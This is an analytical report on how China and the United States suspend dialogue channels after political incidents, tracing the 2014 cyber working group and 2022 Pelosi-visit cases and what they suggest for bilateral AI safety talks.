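# Suspension of US–China dialogue channels after political incidents, and what it implies for talks on AI safety

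## What the channels are and what it means to suspend one

China and the United States trade heavily with each other and compete for influence in Asia, and their ships and aircraft often meet at close range in the western Pacific. To keep the rivalry manageable, the two governments maintain dialogue channels, which are agreed, recurring ways to talk about a subject, such as working groups, annual talks or hotlines. The subjects include trade, drugs, climate change, safety at sea and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

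Sometimes one government closes some of these channels after a political incident. China did so in 2014 over criminal charges against its officers and in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan. In 2023, both governments pulled back from planned or proposed talks because of a balloon. The channels that close are often the ones meant to keep an accident from growing into a crisis. According to International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), a study of how the two countries handle military incidents, these closures have cut off exchange during periods of high tension, when it is most valuable.

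### The layers of contact

The highest channel is between the presidents. Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States on 23–25 September 2026, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the results, which include a Board of Trade, an AI Dialogue and a separate channel for AI incidents. Summits also affect all the lower channels. Most of the military ones came out of two earlier summits, in 1998 and 2014, and channels that leaders set up this way are vulnerable when the leaders fall out.

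Ministers meet during visits and on the sidelines of conferences. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, met his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly defence conference in Singapore, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) listed open lines of military communication among their topics. Trade has its own ministerial track. Economic teams finished a round of talks in New York just before Xi's 2026 visit, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

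Working groups bring together officials a few ranks lower, who can go into detail. One on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. The United States sent a principal director from the Pentagon's policy office, and China sent a senior colonel. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed further channels and faster ways to communicate.

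The oldest regular military talks still running are held under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998. Naval and air officers meet roughly once a year to discuss how their crews should behave when they encounter each other, and to review non-binding rules from 2014 on communicating, keeping a safe distance and avoiding simulated attacks. The latest meeting was in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Military-to-military contacts consist of talks, calls and visits between the two armed forces and defence ministries, and their number varies widely. Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore*, put the peak at 41 exchanges in 2014 and the level under the first Trump administration at fewer than twenty a year.

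There are also three hotlines, which Kevin Chen lists in a 2023 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore: a presidential line from 1998, a link between the defence ministries from 2008 and a line for problems in orbit from 2015. On the ministries' line, the Defense Telephone Link, the side that wants a call asks for it at least 48 hours ahead, and the other side has 24 hours to respond. On the Chinese end, the request goes to an office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, rather than to the officer the Americans want to reach. Pacific Forum, a policy institute, adds that senior Chinese officers cannot speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until party leaders have approved their talking points.

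So the Link is slow, and probably of little help in the first hours of an emergency. It has been more useful for preventing one. In the autumn of 2020, rumours spread in Beijing that the United States was about to attack the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where China has outposts. US defence officials used the Link to say that the rumours were false. A former US official told International Crisis Group that their Chinese counterparts later described this information as extremely important.

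Unlike the other channels, law-enforcement cooperation produces arrests as well as discussion, so a government that suspends it withholds results the other side can count. According to the September 2026 summit text, the two countries' drug agencies jointly broke several cases and caught dozens of suspects.

Track II talks are unofficial meetings between scholars, scientists or former officials. Swaine (2024) drew on many years of such meetings about how the two countries might prevent or manage a crisis. In Track 1.5 talks, serving officials also take part. Chen recommends both because they commit nobody to anything. This also limits them, because a retired admiral can explain how Beijing might interpret a signal but cannot send one.

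### Five ways a channel stops

Officials and reporters use "suspended", "cancelled", "postponed" and "frozen" loosely, sometimes for the same event. The distinctions matter because the actions differ in how public they are and in how a government can reverse them.

A suspension is an announced halt to a channel with no end date, so the channel may later resume. Beijing suspended the activities of a joint working group on cyber security in 2014 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel*). A cancellation calls off a particular planned meeting or call. Beijing used both terms in 2022, "canceling" three sets of military talks and "suspending" cooperation or talks in five civilian fields (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*). The ministry gave no dates for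 either, so readers could not tell whether the canceled talks were off for that year or permanently.

One side can also quietly refuse contact, by declining or not answering requests for a call or meeting while the channel formally stays open. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports one such refusal in November 2024. In June 2023 Rising, of the Associated Press, reported that by an American count China had declined or ignored more than a dozen Pentagon requests for talks with senior leaders since 2021. That same week a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, insisted that engagement between the two militaries had not been suspended (Asia News Network, 2023), which is compatible with the American count.

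A dispute over protocol can also disguise a refusal to talk. For more than a year after Austin took office in 2021, he had no contact with any Chinese counterpart, partly because Washington wanted him to speak to a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission and Beijing offered the defence minister, who ranks lower. Each side could say that it had proposed a call and the other had turned it down.

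A postponement puts off a meeting and promises, at least by implication, another date. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chose this form when he put off a trip to Beijing in February 2023. Levine and Freeman (2023), writing for the United States Institute of Peace, stressed that he had "postponed, not canceled" the visit, because a new date could show that diplomacy still worked. (Elsewhere in the same article they wrote that he had "canceled" it, which gives an idea of how slippery the vocabulary is.)

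The last kind of closure is the quiet lapse, in which meetings stop and neither government announces it. International Crisis Group reported in 2022 that the Defense Consultative Talks, a channel for senior defence officials, had not met since 2014. Cancelling a single meeting can also lead to a lapse. A dialogue between the two countries' joint staffs first met in November 2017. Beijing called off the second meeting in 2018, after Washington imposed sanctions over Chinese purchases of Russian arms, and the dialogue had still not met again by 2022.

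The difference matters first because a government sends a message by announcing a suspension. Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese scholar of the military relationship whom International Crisis Group cites, called the cancelling or delaying of meetings "a low-cost but highly indicative policy tool". Nobody loses territory or trade, and the government can name the offence in front of the other government, the public at home and third countries. But after closing a channel publicly, it needs some public reason to reopen it.

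A lapse or a refusal sends a weaker signal than an announced suspension, and officials can deny that they meant to send one. They can blame the calendar, the agenda or the choice of counterpart, and later resume without explaining themselves. In 2024 Beijing went from quietly declining nuclear arms control talks to publicly suspending them. The two governments had held such talks in November 2023. By the following July, China Daily noted, US officials were telling reporters that China had declined a follow-up meeting. A Foreign Ministry spokesman then announced that China would hold off on a new round, and Arms Control Association's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* quotes his reason, American arms sales to Taiwan. The announcement added a public grievance and a public condition, but no meetings were taking place before or after it.

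A count of suspensions based on official announcements will include governments that announce them but miss those that quietly let talks lapse, so it will tend to make the governments that announce suspensions look worse.

### What each government says about keeping channels open

The American position, at least since 2021, is that communication prevents accidents and that neither side should use it as a reward or a punishment. Austin (2023) stated this most fully in *A Shared Vision for the Indo-Pacific*, a speech to the Singapore conference: "Dialogue is not a reward. It is a necessity." He argued that the more the two militaries talk, the less likely they are to misread each other. The next day he cited the collision of April 2001, when a Chinese fighter and a US Navy reconnaissance plane struck each other near Hainan island and the Chinese pilot died. He said the crisis was very difficult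 to manage even though the two governments were talking then, so a similar accident without clear communication would be worse (U.S. Department of Defense, *Austin Says U.S. Will Continue Push for Open Indo-Pacific*, 2023). The example also shows that existing channels did not make that crisis easy to manage.

The second Trump administration has taken much the same position. In July 2026, a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, told guests at the Chinese embassy that his department was "actively repairing a once broken military-to-military channel" (Robson, 2026).

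Washington has not always followed the principle. It suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and President Clinton did not resume them until 1993, according to *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan, 2014), a report for Congress. The first Trump administration abandoned the Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, a high-level forum, two years after it began in 2017. Some American critics doubt that the talks are worth much. They complain that Chinese delegates recite talking points and are junior to their American counterparts, and that the talks produce nothing tangible.

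Beijing consistently argues that talks need sincerity and the right conditions, and that the other side's conduct can destroy both. Its wording varies from case to case. In 2014 the Foreign Ministry cited a "lack of sincerity". In February 2023 the defence ministry said that American conduct had not created the "due atmosphere" for a call (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*). That May, Tan said that dialogue could not go ahead "without principle and bottom line", and in July 2024 the Foreign Ministry asked Washington to create the "necessary conditions for dialogue and exchange".

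These conditions are flexible, which suits the government that sets them, but occasionally one is concrete. In 2023 Beijing said it was refusing meetings with Austin because Washington had sanctioned Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister. Austin replied that Russia had sanctioned him, and that he could still talk to the Russian minister if he wanted to. At the embassy event in July 2026, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, named four "red lines": Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. These are a rough guide to what is likely to give offence.

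The diplomatic language also reflects a more strategic objection. At the 2023 conference, Li said the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from Chinese waters and airspace (Michigan Public, 2023). Some Chinese analysts go further. They argue that because American forces constantly operate near China's coast, while Chinese forces seldom operate near America's, rules that make encounters safer mostly "provide safety" to the American side and may make its crews less restrained. One analyst told International Crisis Group, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." On this view, uncertainty is useful because it discourages patrols by making them riskier. The interviews were anonymous and mostly with current or former staff of government or military think-tanks. They show how people close to the policy reason, but they don't establish what the policy is.

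Other Chinese experts disagree. Haenle cites Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at China's National Defense University, who wanted high-level exchanges resumed to "enhance trust and dispel doubts". In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a military affairs expert said that regular talks could reduce miscalculation and keep incidents from escalating. Official practice falls between the two positions. Beijing attends the maritime safety talks, which signals that it does not want a major accident, but it also uses them to protest against the American presence. The Americans want the talks limited to technical matters. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation did not turn up after a dispute over the agenda.

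These two positions give Beijing leverage. If one government says publicly that it needs the talks and the other says they depend on good behaviour, the second can put pressure on the first by withholding them. The extent of that leverage is unclear, since Beijing also wants to avoid a crisis. Its tone is currently warm. In November 2026 a defence ministry spokesman said that China "values strategic communication with the U.S. military", according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). But he was speaking about six weeks after a friendly summit, and what officials say when relations are good is weak evidence of what they will do after an incident.

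### Five questions to ask of each case

Past behaviour is better evidence, provided that the cases are comparable. Five questions help to make them so.

1. What was the trigger, meaning the event that a government named as its reason? The named reason may not be the only one, but it is the one on which the government staked its public position.
2. Who closed what, and in which of the five ways?
3. What stayed open? A government that stops its climate talks but keeps its embassy and its leaders' calls is choosing, and the choice says something about which channels it thinks it can spare.
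4. How long did the closure last? The clock runs until restoration, which means the first meeting or call in the channel after it closed, or the start of a body that replaces it.
5. What did the other side give to get the channel back? It might be an apology, the lifting of a sanction, a summit or nothing at all. This is usually the hardest to establish, because neither government likes to admit to having paid, and a channel may reopen simply because enough time has gone by.

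## The 2014 case: China leaves the cyber working group after the indictment of five officers

The US–China Cyber Working Group existed for thirteen months and, as far as public records show, met twice. Beijing suspended it on 19 May 2014, the day American prosecutors announced hacking charges against five Chinese army officers. The group never met again, though the two governments later set up other bodies to discuss the same subject.

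### Why the two governments set it up

In early 2013 Washington and Beijing were accusing each other of hacking. In February the American security company Mandiant published a report that blamed a Chinese army unit for stealing huge amounts of data, mostly from US companies. Beijing called the report "groundless" and said that attacks from the United States often hit its defence ministry's websites. In March President Obama said that some of the hacking of American firms was state-sponsored, and Beijing repeated an offer to hold talks. US Secretary of State John Kerry announced the cyber working group during a visit to Beijing on 13 April, according to AFP's *China, US to set up cybersecurity working group* (2013).

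Just before the working group's first meeting, Nelson explained in *The Limits of Cybersecurity Talks* that Washington had started the talks to press China about the theft of trade secrets, and she thought quick progress unlikely. Chinese officials had no comparable demand. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace* (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos, 2016), a RAND study that drew on interviews with officials, officers and scholars in Beijing in May 2015, concluded that the Chinese side saw cyber talks mostly as a way to appease American irritation. One interviewee guessed that the subject was among Washington's top five concerns in the relationship but outside Beijing's top ten.

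A month before the working group first met, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began releasing documents about American surveillance. The BBC's *US-China cyber security working group meets* reports his claim that the agency had led more than 61,000 hacking operations worldwide, many of them against targets in Hong Kong and mainland China. The group still met, in Washington on 8 July 2013. Christopher Painter, the US coordinator for cyber issues, and Dai Bing of the Chinese foreign ministry led the talks.

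The two sides mainly made plans to talk more about international norms for conduct in cyberspace, bring their national computer emergency response teams into closer contact, and meet again by the end of the year. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2013) records that they also recognised the group as "the main platform for bilateral talks on cyber issues".

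The second meeting took place in the first week of December 2013. Segal, in *Chinese Predictions for Cyberspace in 2014*, found no public account of the discussions and noted that such dialogues often aim to reduce mistrust rather than produce tangible results. The most substantial agreement of the period came outside the working group, at a UN experts' meeting in June 2013. China accepted there that existing international law applies to cyberspace, a position it had previously opposed (Arms Control Today, 2013).

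### What the prosecutors alleged

The five officers belonged to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the unit that Mandiant had identified. A grand jury in western Pennsylvania indicted them on 31 counts, including economic espionage, theft of trade secrets and identity theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, three of them hacked or tried to hack five companies and a trade union, and the other two supported them, for instance by managing the internet domains they used. The alleged conduct ran from 2006 to 2014.

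In 2010, one officer allegedly stole designs for pipes and pipe supports from Westinghouse, which was building four nuclear power plants in China and negotiating terms with a Chinese state-owned company. In 2012, another allegedly took thousands of files from SolarWorld, a solar panel maker, covering its costs, cash flow and lawyers' advice on a trade case. He also allegedly took emails from leaders of the United Steelworkers union about their strategy in disputes over Chinese trade practices. Harold and colleagues point out that every victim was a business partner or legal opponent of Chinese firms, and that little of the stolen material was intellectual property. Most of it was information useful in negotiations or lawsuits against the victims.

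The United States had never charged state actors with this kind of hacking, and hardly anyone expected a trial, since Beijing was not going to hand over its officers. In *Combating State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage*, Anderson (2014), an FBI official at the press conference, gave the reason for going to court: "Diplomatic efforts and public exposure have failed to curtail these activities." The working group had first met only ten months earlier. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the announcement had been planned for at least a year, since about the time the two governments were setting up the group. Washington seems to have prepared the talks and the prosecution at the same time.

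The US government probably also knew that the charges would lead China to suspend the talks. Robert Daly, one of several China specialists who debated the indictment on the website ChinaFile that week, assumed that American officials had expected the suspension and gone ahead anyway, partly "for lack of a better idea".

### Beijing's answer

The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Qin Gang, said the same day that the charges rested on "deliberately fabricated facts", violated the basic norms of international relations and endangered cooperation between the two countries. He said Beijing had protested and had urged Washington to "immediately correct its mistake and withdraw the 'indictment'". He denied that the Chinese government or military had ever taken part in the cyber theft of trade secrets, and said China was itself a victim of large-scale American cyber theft, wiretapping and surveillance.

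The spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned the working group only in the last paragraph of his statement. He said China had decided to suspend the group's activities because of "the lack of sincerity on the part of the US" about settling cyber issues through dialogue, and that China would react further as the situation developed.

China's reaction did not extend to other channels, as far as the record shows. Daly had feared for the military relationship, which had been improving. China's top general had visited Washington the week before the indictment, and the Chinese navy was due to join an American-led exercise for the first time that summer. But by Haenle's count, military exchanges peaked in 2014, and in November the two governments signed two memoranda on military confidence-building. The yearly Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the main ministerial meeting between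 the two countries, went ahead in July. Beijing put more pressure on American technology companies in China, though Segal, in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014*, attributes part of that to Snowden's revelations.

### The dispute over attribution

The United States and China disagreed about both attribution (the public finding of who was behind an intrusion) and whether the conduct was wrong.

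Mandiant had traced more than 100 intrusions across 20 sectors of the American economy to Unit 61398. Chinese officials replied that nobody can establish with certainty who launched a cyberattack, even if it came from a Chinese internet address. They often added that China has 600 million internet users and cannot police them all. Harold and colleagues observe that this last argument hardly works when the accused are serving soldiers.

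In private, only one of the people interviewed in Beijing flatly denied that China hacked for commercial gain. Several complained that China was bad at attribution, or working out who was behind an attack. This may be the more serious objection, because the United States believes it can catch China breaking a rule on hacking, while China doubts that it could catch the United States. A rule with penalties would then mainly bind China. Two senior interviewees proposed a standing joint group that could, among other things, investigate claims of hacking and reach a shared finding.

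Greg Austin, then at the EastWest Institute think-tank, wrote that nobody outside the intelligence agencies could be sure of the facts behind the American case. He also doubted that spying explained much of SolarWorld's trouble, because the whole industry had built too many factories (Greg Austin (2014), in *Cyber Détente is Possible*). Jon Lindsay, another contributor to the ChinaFile debate, found the indictment's evidence persuasive and thought it set a high standard for any Chinese counter-accusation.

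Snowden's disclosures had let Beijing answer the charges, whatever the evidence, by saying that Washington did the same on a larger scale. A reporter put this to Eric Holder, the US attorney general, when he announced the charges. He replied that all nations gather intelligence but that these officers had used "intelligence tools to gain commercial advantage" (eWeek's *Justice Department Charges Chinese Military Officers With Hacking*). Li Baodong, a Chinese vice foreign minister, rejected this distinction in June 2014 as a double standard that one country had drawn up for its own benefit. Harold and colleagues concede that the distinction does not come from international law. It also fits the American economy better than the Chinese one, in which the state and large companies are closely tied.

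The talks had previously continued despite both the hacking and its exposure. Greg Austin stresses that China stayed in the group after Snowden's revelations and that the United States stayed despite what it considered continued egregious hacking. In May 2013 the Pentagon told Congress that the Chinese military was conducting cyber operations against American networks, and the group held its first meeting two months later. So Beijing had tolerated an official public attribution, but it left the group when prosecutors publicly accused five serving officers of crimes and printed their photographs. A year later many of the RAND interviewees still seemed genuinely outraged, and one senior figure said that the United States should get down on its knees and beg for forgiveness.

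### How the talks came back

On 26 June 2014, weeks after China left the group, Daniel Russel, an assistant secretary of state, said that American officials would press for it to resume at the July dialogue in Beijing (Pennington, *US seeks resumption of cyber talks with China*, 2014). The officials went with some optimism but made no progress, according to FCW's *No thawing of cyber tensions on Kerry's Beijing trip* (2014). Yang Jiechi, China's senior diplomat, said he hoped the United States would "create conditions" for dialogue on the issue.

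During the visit, the *New York Times* reported that Chinese hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the records of US government employees. Kerry told journalists that he had not raised it with his hosts because he had only just heard of it. The cyber working group could have taken up the matter, but it was no longer meeting.

Unofficial talks did not immediately replace the official ones. A research institute in Washington and one in Beijing had started a Track II dialogue on cyber issues in 2009, and a growing number of officials attended. The dialogue paused in mid-2013, when official talks were beginning, and resumed only in February 2015, nine months after China suspended the working group.

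By May 2015 the official Chinese position had not changed. The RAND interviewees insisted that formal talks could not restart while the officers were under indictment. But some of them, at think-tanks close to the government and the military, suggested that the two governments could create a new body with a different name, outside the old group's parent forum. This body would have no connection with the indictment, so Beijing could join it without dropping its demand.

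Meanwhile, pressure on Beijing was growing. In April 2015, Obama signed an order that allowed his government to freeze the property of people engaged in serious malicious cyber activity. By September, just before Xi Jinping's state visit, news reports said the United States was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Nine days before the summit, Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of political and legal affairs, to Washington to settle the matter before Xi arrived.

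The two presidents announced on 25 September that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. They also promised that each side would answer the other's requests for help with investigations. A new ministerial dialogue on cybercrime would meet twice a year and review how well each side handled those requests, with a hotline for requests that stalled. A separate group of senior experts would discuss norms. The White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015) lists these terms.

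Beijing had thus accepted the distinction between commercial and other spying that Li Baodong had rejected fifteen months earlier. Harold and colleagues suggest that it could do so without losing face because it had never admitted to commercial hacking or officially defended it.

The ministerial dialogue first met in early December 2015 and again in June 2016. Its work was basic. After the second meeting, the American co-chair, Suzanne Spaulding, said she was pleased to have temporary email addresses for exchanging information and looked forward to permanent ones. The two sides had held one joint exercise and still had to test the hotline (The Diplomat's *China-US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016)). The experts' group first met on 11 May 2016, in what *U.S., China cyber group holds first talks since September pact* (Mohammed, 2016) described as apparently "a fresh start".

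The dialogue was suspended for about 18 and a half months, from 19 May 2014 to early December 2015. Talks on international norms, which had taken up much of the old group's time, did not resume for almost exactly two years. Ministers still raised cybersecurity in July 2014 and again in the summer of 2015, and Meng negotiated an agreement on it, but there were no regular talks between the officials who knew the subject. The Diplomat therefore goes a little too far in writing that, apart from quiet contacts, the two countries had not officially discussed cybersecurity at all between May 2014 and December 2015.

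Beijing returned to talks without securing the withdrawal of the charges, which it had demanded. Harold and colleagues found no sign that Washington conceded anything in return for the agreement, although the few Chinese contacts they spoke to afterwards thought it had eased the threat of sanctions for a time. The suspension therefore gave Beijing little leverage in this case. Washington wanted the talks, but it could threaten sanctions, and Xi did not want the summit spoiled.

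### What happened to the hacking

In June 2016 the security company FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, published the most detailed public count. Its report, *Redline Drawn* (2016), covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. FireEye found 262 successful network intrusions from early 2013 onwards, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. The monthly figure fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Between September 2015 and June 2016 FireEye still saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

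FireEye found that the decline in Chinese cyber-espionage began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made their agreement. Activity dropped further just before Xi's visit. Some security executives and government advisers read the decline as evidence that Beijing was keeping its promise (Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016)), but the dates don't support giving the promise most of the credit.

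The indictment and the closure of the working group also came in mid-2014, and FireEye lists the indictment as one of several causes of the decline in detected hacking. Xi was also reorganising the military's cyber units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain, and a series of public reports had exposed the hackers' methods. The data cannot separate these causes. They also cover only the activity FireEye could see, which depended on who its customers were. Hackers who had become better at hiding would look the same as hackers who had stopped, and Xi had reportedly called for better tradecraft after Obama complained to him in June 2013. A senior American official told Reuters that the government was not yet ready to say China was fully complying (NDTV).

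### Did the suspension matter?

Graham Webster, another ChinaFile contributor, thought within days of the suspension that it probably mattered little. Both governments struggled even internally to agree on terms and principles for cyberspace, so a group that met every few months was unlikely to get far. "It's no great harm if nonproductive efforts get suspended," Webster wrote. The group's thin record supports him, and so does the FireEye count, since the hacking fell fastest while the regular talks were suspended.

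Segal disagreed and called the suspension bad for both sides, because both had an interest in avoiding a cyber conflict and in stopping third parties from attacking power grids and other critical systems. Other international forums discussed these problems, but he thought real progress needed bilateral talks. The FireEye count doesn't test this argument, because it measures theft and Segal was worried about accidents and misunderstandings. No crisis from either is known to have occurred during the suspension, though that may have been luck.

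It is doubtful that the suspension delayed the central pledge of the September 2015 agreement, on commercial theft. Four months before the summit, most of the RAND interviewees thought an agreement with Washington was neither likely nor particularly necessary. Beijing then accepted one in a few weeks, under threat of sanctions and through a party leader who had no part in the old group. Harold and colleagues offer other possible reasons, including that stolen secrets were proving less valuable than expected and that Beijing wanted more control over its freelance hackers. None of these depends on diplomats having met in the meantime. If anything, the indictment may have brought the pledge forward by showing that Washington was prepared to act.

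In July 2013 the group planned to bring the two countries' emergency response teams together and to discuss norms. In the spring of 2016 officials were still exchanging temporary email addresses and holding a first meeting on norms. They could probably have done this in 2014 or 2015 if the group had kept meeting. The suspension probably delayed slow but useful routine work by about two years and had little effect on the main bargain.

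This is the closest precedent for talks on AI, because China closed the talks on hacking over an accusation of hacking. The climate talks that Beijing stopped in 2022 were unrelated to the dispute, which was over a visit to Taiwan. If one government carried out an intrusion with AI and the other publicly traced it to that government, the AI Dialogue could be suspended in the same way. This would not necessarily happen, since later American indictments of Chinese hackers closed no channel. The working group was especially vulnerable because it was new and had achieved little, one side wanted it much more than the other, and it had no agreed procedure for handling an accusation. The ministerial dialogue that followed had such a procedure, at least on paper, in its rules for requesting help and its hotline.

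## The 2022 case: eight measures after the Pelosi visit to Taiwan

On 5 August 2022, Beijing closed eight channels at once, two days after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, left Taiwan. In 2014 it had closed only one group, which dealt with the subject in dispute. None of the eight channels closed in 2022 dealt with American politicians' visits to Taiwan, and several, such as the talks on climate change and drugs, were unrelated to the island.

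Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and objects to official contact between the self-governing island and other countries. Pelosi was the most senior American politician to visit since Speaker Newt Gingrich in 1997. *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Shattuck, 2026) describes Beijing's reaction to Gingrich's visit as fairly muted. In 2022, Beijing held large military exercises around the island, fired missiles over it, and imposed sanctions on Pelosi and her family. Because it took these steps in addition to closing dialogue channels, the effect of the closures is hard to isolate.

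### The Chinese justification and the American reply

Wang Wenbin, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, defended the measures at length five days later (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 10, 2022*, 2022). He said that Beijing builds its relations with other countries on the one-China principle, under which Taiwan belongs to China, and that Pelosi had violated it with the US government's "connivance and support". He said that she was the third-highest political figure in the United States, had flown in on a US military aircraft and had described the visit as official. He added that Beijing had been warning Washington for four months, so Washington had no reason to be surprised. The defence ministry called the cancellation of military talks "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate" (Jiang, *China's Defense Ministry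 defends cancellation of military talks*, 2022).

On 4 August, before the closures, the White House summoned the Chinese ambassador, Qin Gang, to protest against the exercises. Qin had announced the suspension of the cyber group in 2014, when he was Foreign Ministry spokesman. John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, called the closures an "irresponsible act" and said that in a tense period "you want to be able to talk" (Defense One's *In ‘Irresponsible Act,’ China Trims Defense Communications with US* (2022)). He also said that the US one-China policy had not changed. Under that policy, the United States recognises Beijing as the only Chinese government but merely acknowledges its view that Taiwan is part of China.

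The two governments disagreed about whether a US president is responsible for a House speaker's travel. Associated Press' *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022) points out that Biden had no authority to stop Pelosi, who led the legislative branch. Beijing's best counterargument is that she flew on a military aircraft, which the executive branch operates. But if Biden could not have prevented the visit, he could have protected the channels only by persuading Pelosi not to go. Shattuck interprets the suspensions as a message that relations would depend on American support for Taiwan, whether or not the president controlled it.

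### What the three military channels did

The first measure concerned the theatre commanders, the senior officers who run each side's forces in a region. In English, the ministry announced it as "Canceling China-U.S. Theater Commanders Talk", which suggests an established series. The Chinese text refers to a phone call, according to the translation in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *ITOW* (2022). When two commanders finally spoke in September 2024, Chinese authorities described it as the first time that talks had taken place at this level, according to the Taipei Times (2024). So in 2022 Beijing seems to have cancelled a planned call rather than an existing channel. Both militaries lost a chance to connect the officers whose ships and aircraft meet most often in the South and East China Seas.

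The Defense Policy Coordination Talks, an annual meeting of officials from the two defence ministries, began in 2005 and in recent years had focused on managing crises. Beijing had never cancelled them before, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*. Officials also use the talks to agree on the year's other military exchanges, which are harder to arrange without them.

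Beijing also cancelled the meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, at which naval and air officers review recent close encounters. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) calls the agreement's working group its "primary means" of discussing safety at sea and in the air directly with the Chinese military. Crews on both sides stood to lose from the cancellation. The Chinese delegation had already stayed away from these talks once, in December 2020, so the step was less drastic than it might look.

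The ministries' officials had last met in September 2021, and the naval and air officers in December 2021. Neither group met in 2022 or 2023. Both meetings were yearly, so the closure cancelled about two rounds of each.

### What the five civilian channels did

The United States needs China's cooperation to deport Chinese citizens who have no right to stay, because China must confirm their nationality and accept them. The Associated Press (2024) reports that American officers arrested more than 37,000 Chinese nationals at the southern border in 2023, ten times the 2022 figure. Suspending cooperation removed the threat of deportation, which probably encouraged some people to come. Other causes included the economic damage from China's Covid lockdowns and the difficulty of getting an American visa, according to Voice of America. Washington clearly lost out from the suspension, and the issue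 mattered even more as a presidential election approached.

Legal assistance in criminal matters means helping the other country's investigators and prosecutors, for instance by supplying evidence. Both countries give and receive this help, so both could lose by stopping it, but there is little public information on how much either government relied on it. The suspension of cooperation against transnational crime is also hard to assess, because the term is broad and overlaps with drugs, smuggling and legal assistance. When ministers discussed the subject again in 2024, their topics included online child sexual exploitation.

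Counternarcotics cooperation was mostly about fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was by then the leading cause of death for Americans aged 18 to 49. Drug makers, many of them in Mexico, buy the precursor chemicals from Chinese companies, and only the Chinese police can close those companies. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the Counternarcotics Working Group Trip to Beijing* (2024), officials said Washington had been missing the kind of help Beijing gave in 2019, when it sent its chemical industry a notice about enforcement and American seizures of fentanyl shipments from China then fell drastically. They wanted the same to happen with precursors.

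However, most of this cooperation had stopped well before Pelosi's visit, so in August 2022 Beijing was mainly withholding the prospect of future help. Reuters' *China, US to cooperate on fentanyl, Beijing hopes for ‘positive energy’* (2024) dates the previous open cooperation on fentanyl to late 2019. A joint group on drug intelligence had last met in 2018, according to DEA's *Tenth Bilateral Drug Intelligence Working Group in Shanghai, China* (2024). The White House officials said that in November 2023 China reported trafficking incidents to an international database for the first time in nearly three years, so it must have stopped reporting around the start of 2021, a year and a half before the suspension.

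The climate talks had been going better. Argus Media's *China halts US climate talks as Taiwan fallout worsens* (2022) reports that in late May 2022 John Kerry, the US climate envoy, praised a joint working group on methane and other ways to cut emissions. The two governments had issued two joint statements in 2021, and Kerry's counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, said they were about to start carrying them out when Pelosi visited Taiwan (Hou, *US responsible for climate talks halt, envoy says*, 2022). Other countries also had an interest in these talks, because China and the United States produce nearly 40 per cent of the world's fossil-fuel emissions.

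### What Beijing left open

The ministry did not mention contacts between the leaders, and Biden and Xi met in Indonesia three months later. The embassies kept working, and a Chinese diplomat in Washington briefed reporters on the day of the announcement. *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit* (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022) reports that Beijing also "stopped short of interrupting economic and trade talks" and was hoping Biden would lift Donald Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods.

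Beijing announced the closure of some military talks, and it also refused contact on defence hotlines that it had formally left open. These lines linked the two countries' defence ministers and their chiefs of staff. General Mark Milley, the top US officer, had called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not going to attack. But in the week of Pelosi's visit, Chinese officers did not answer the Pentagon's calls, according to the South China Morning Post.

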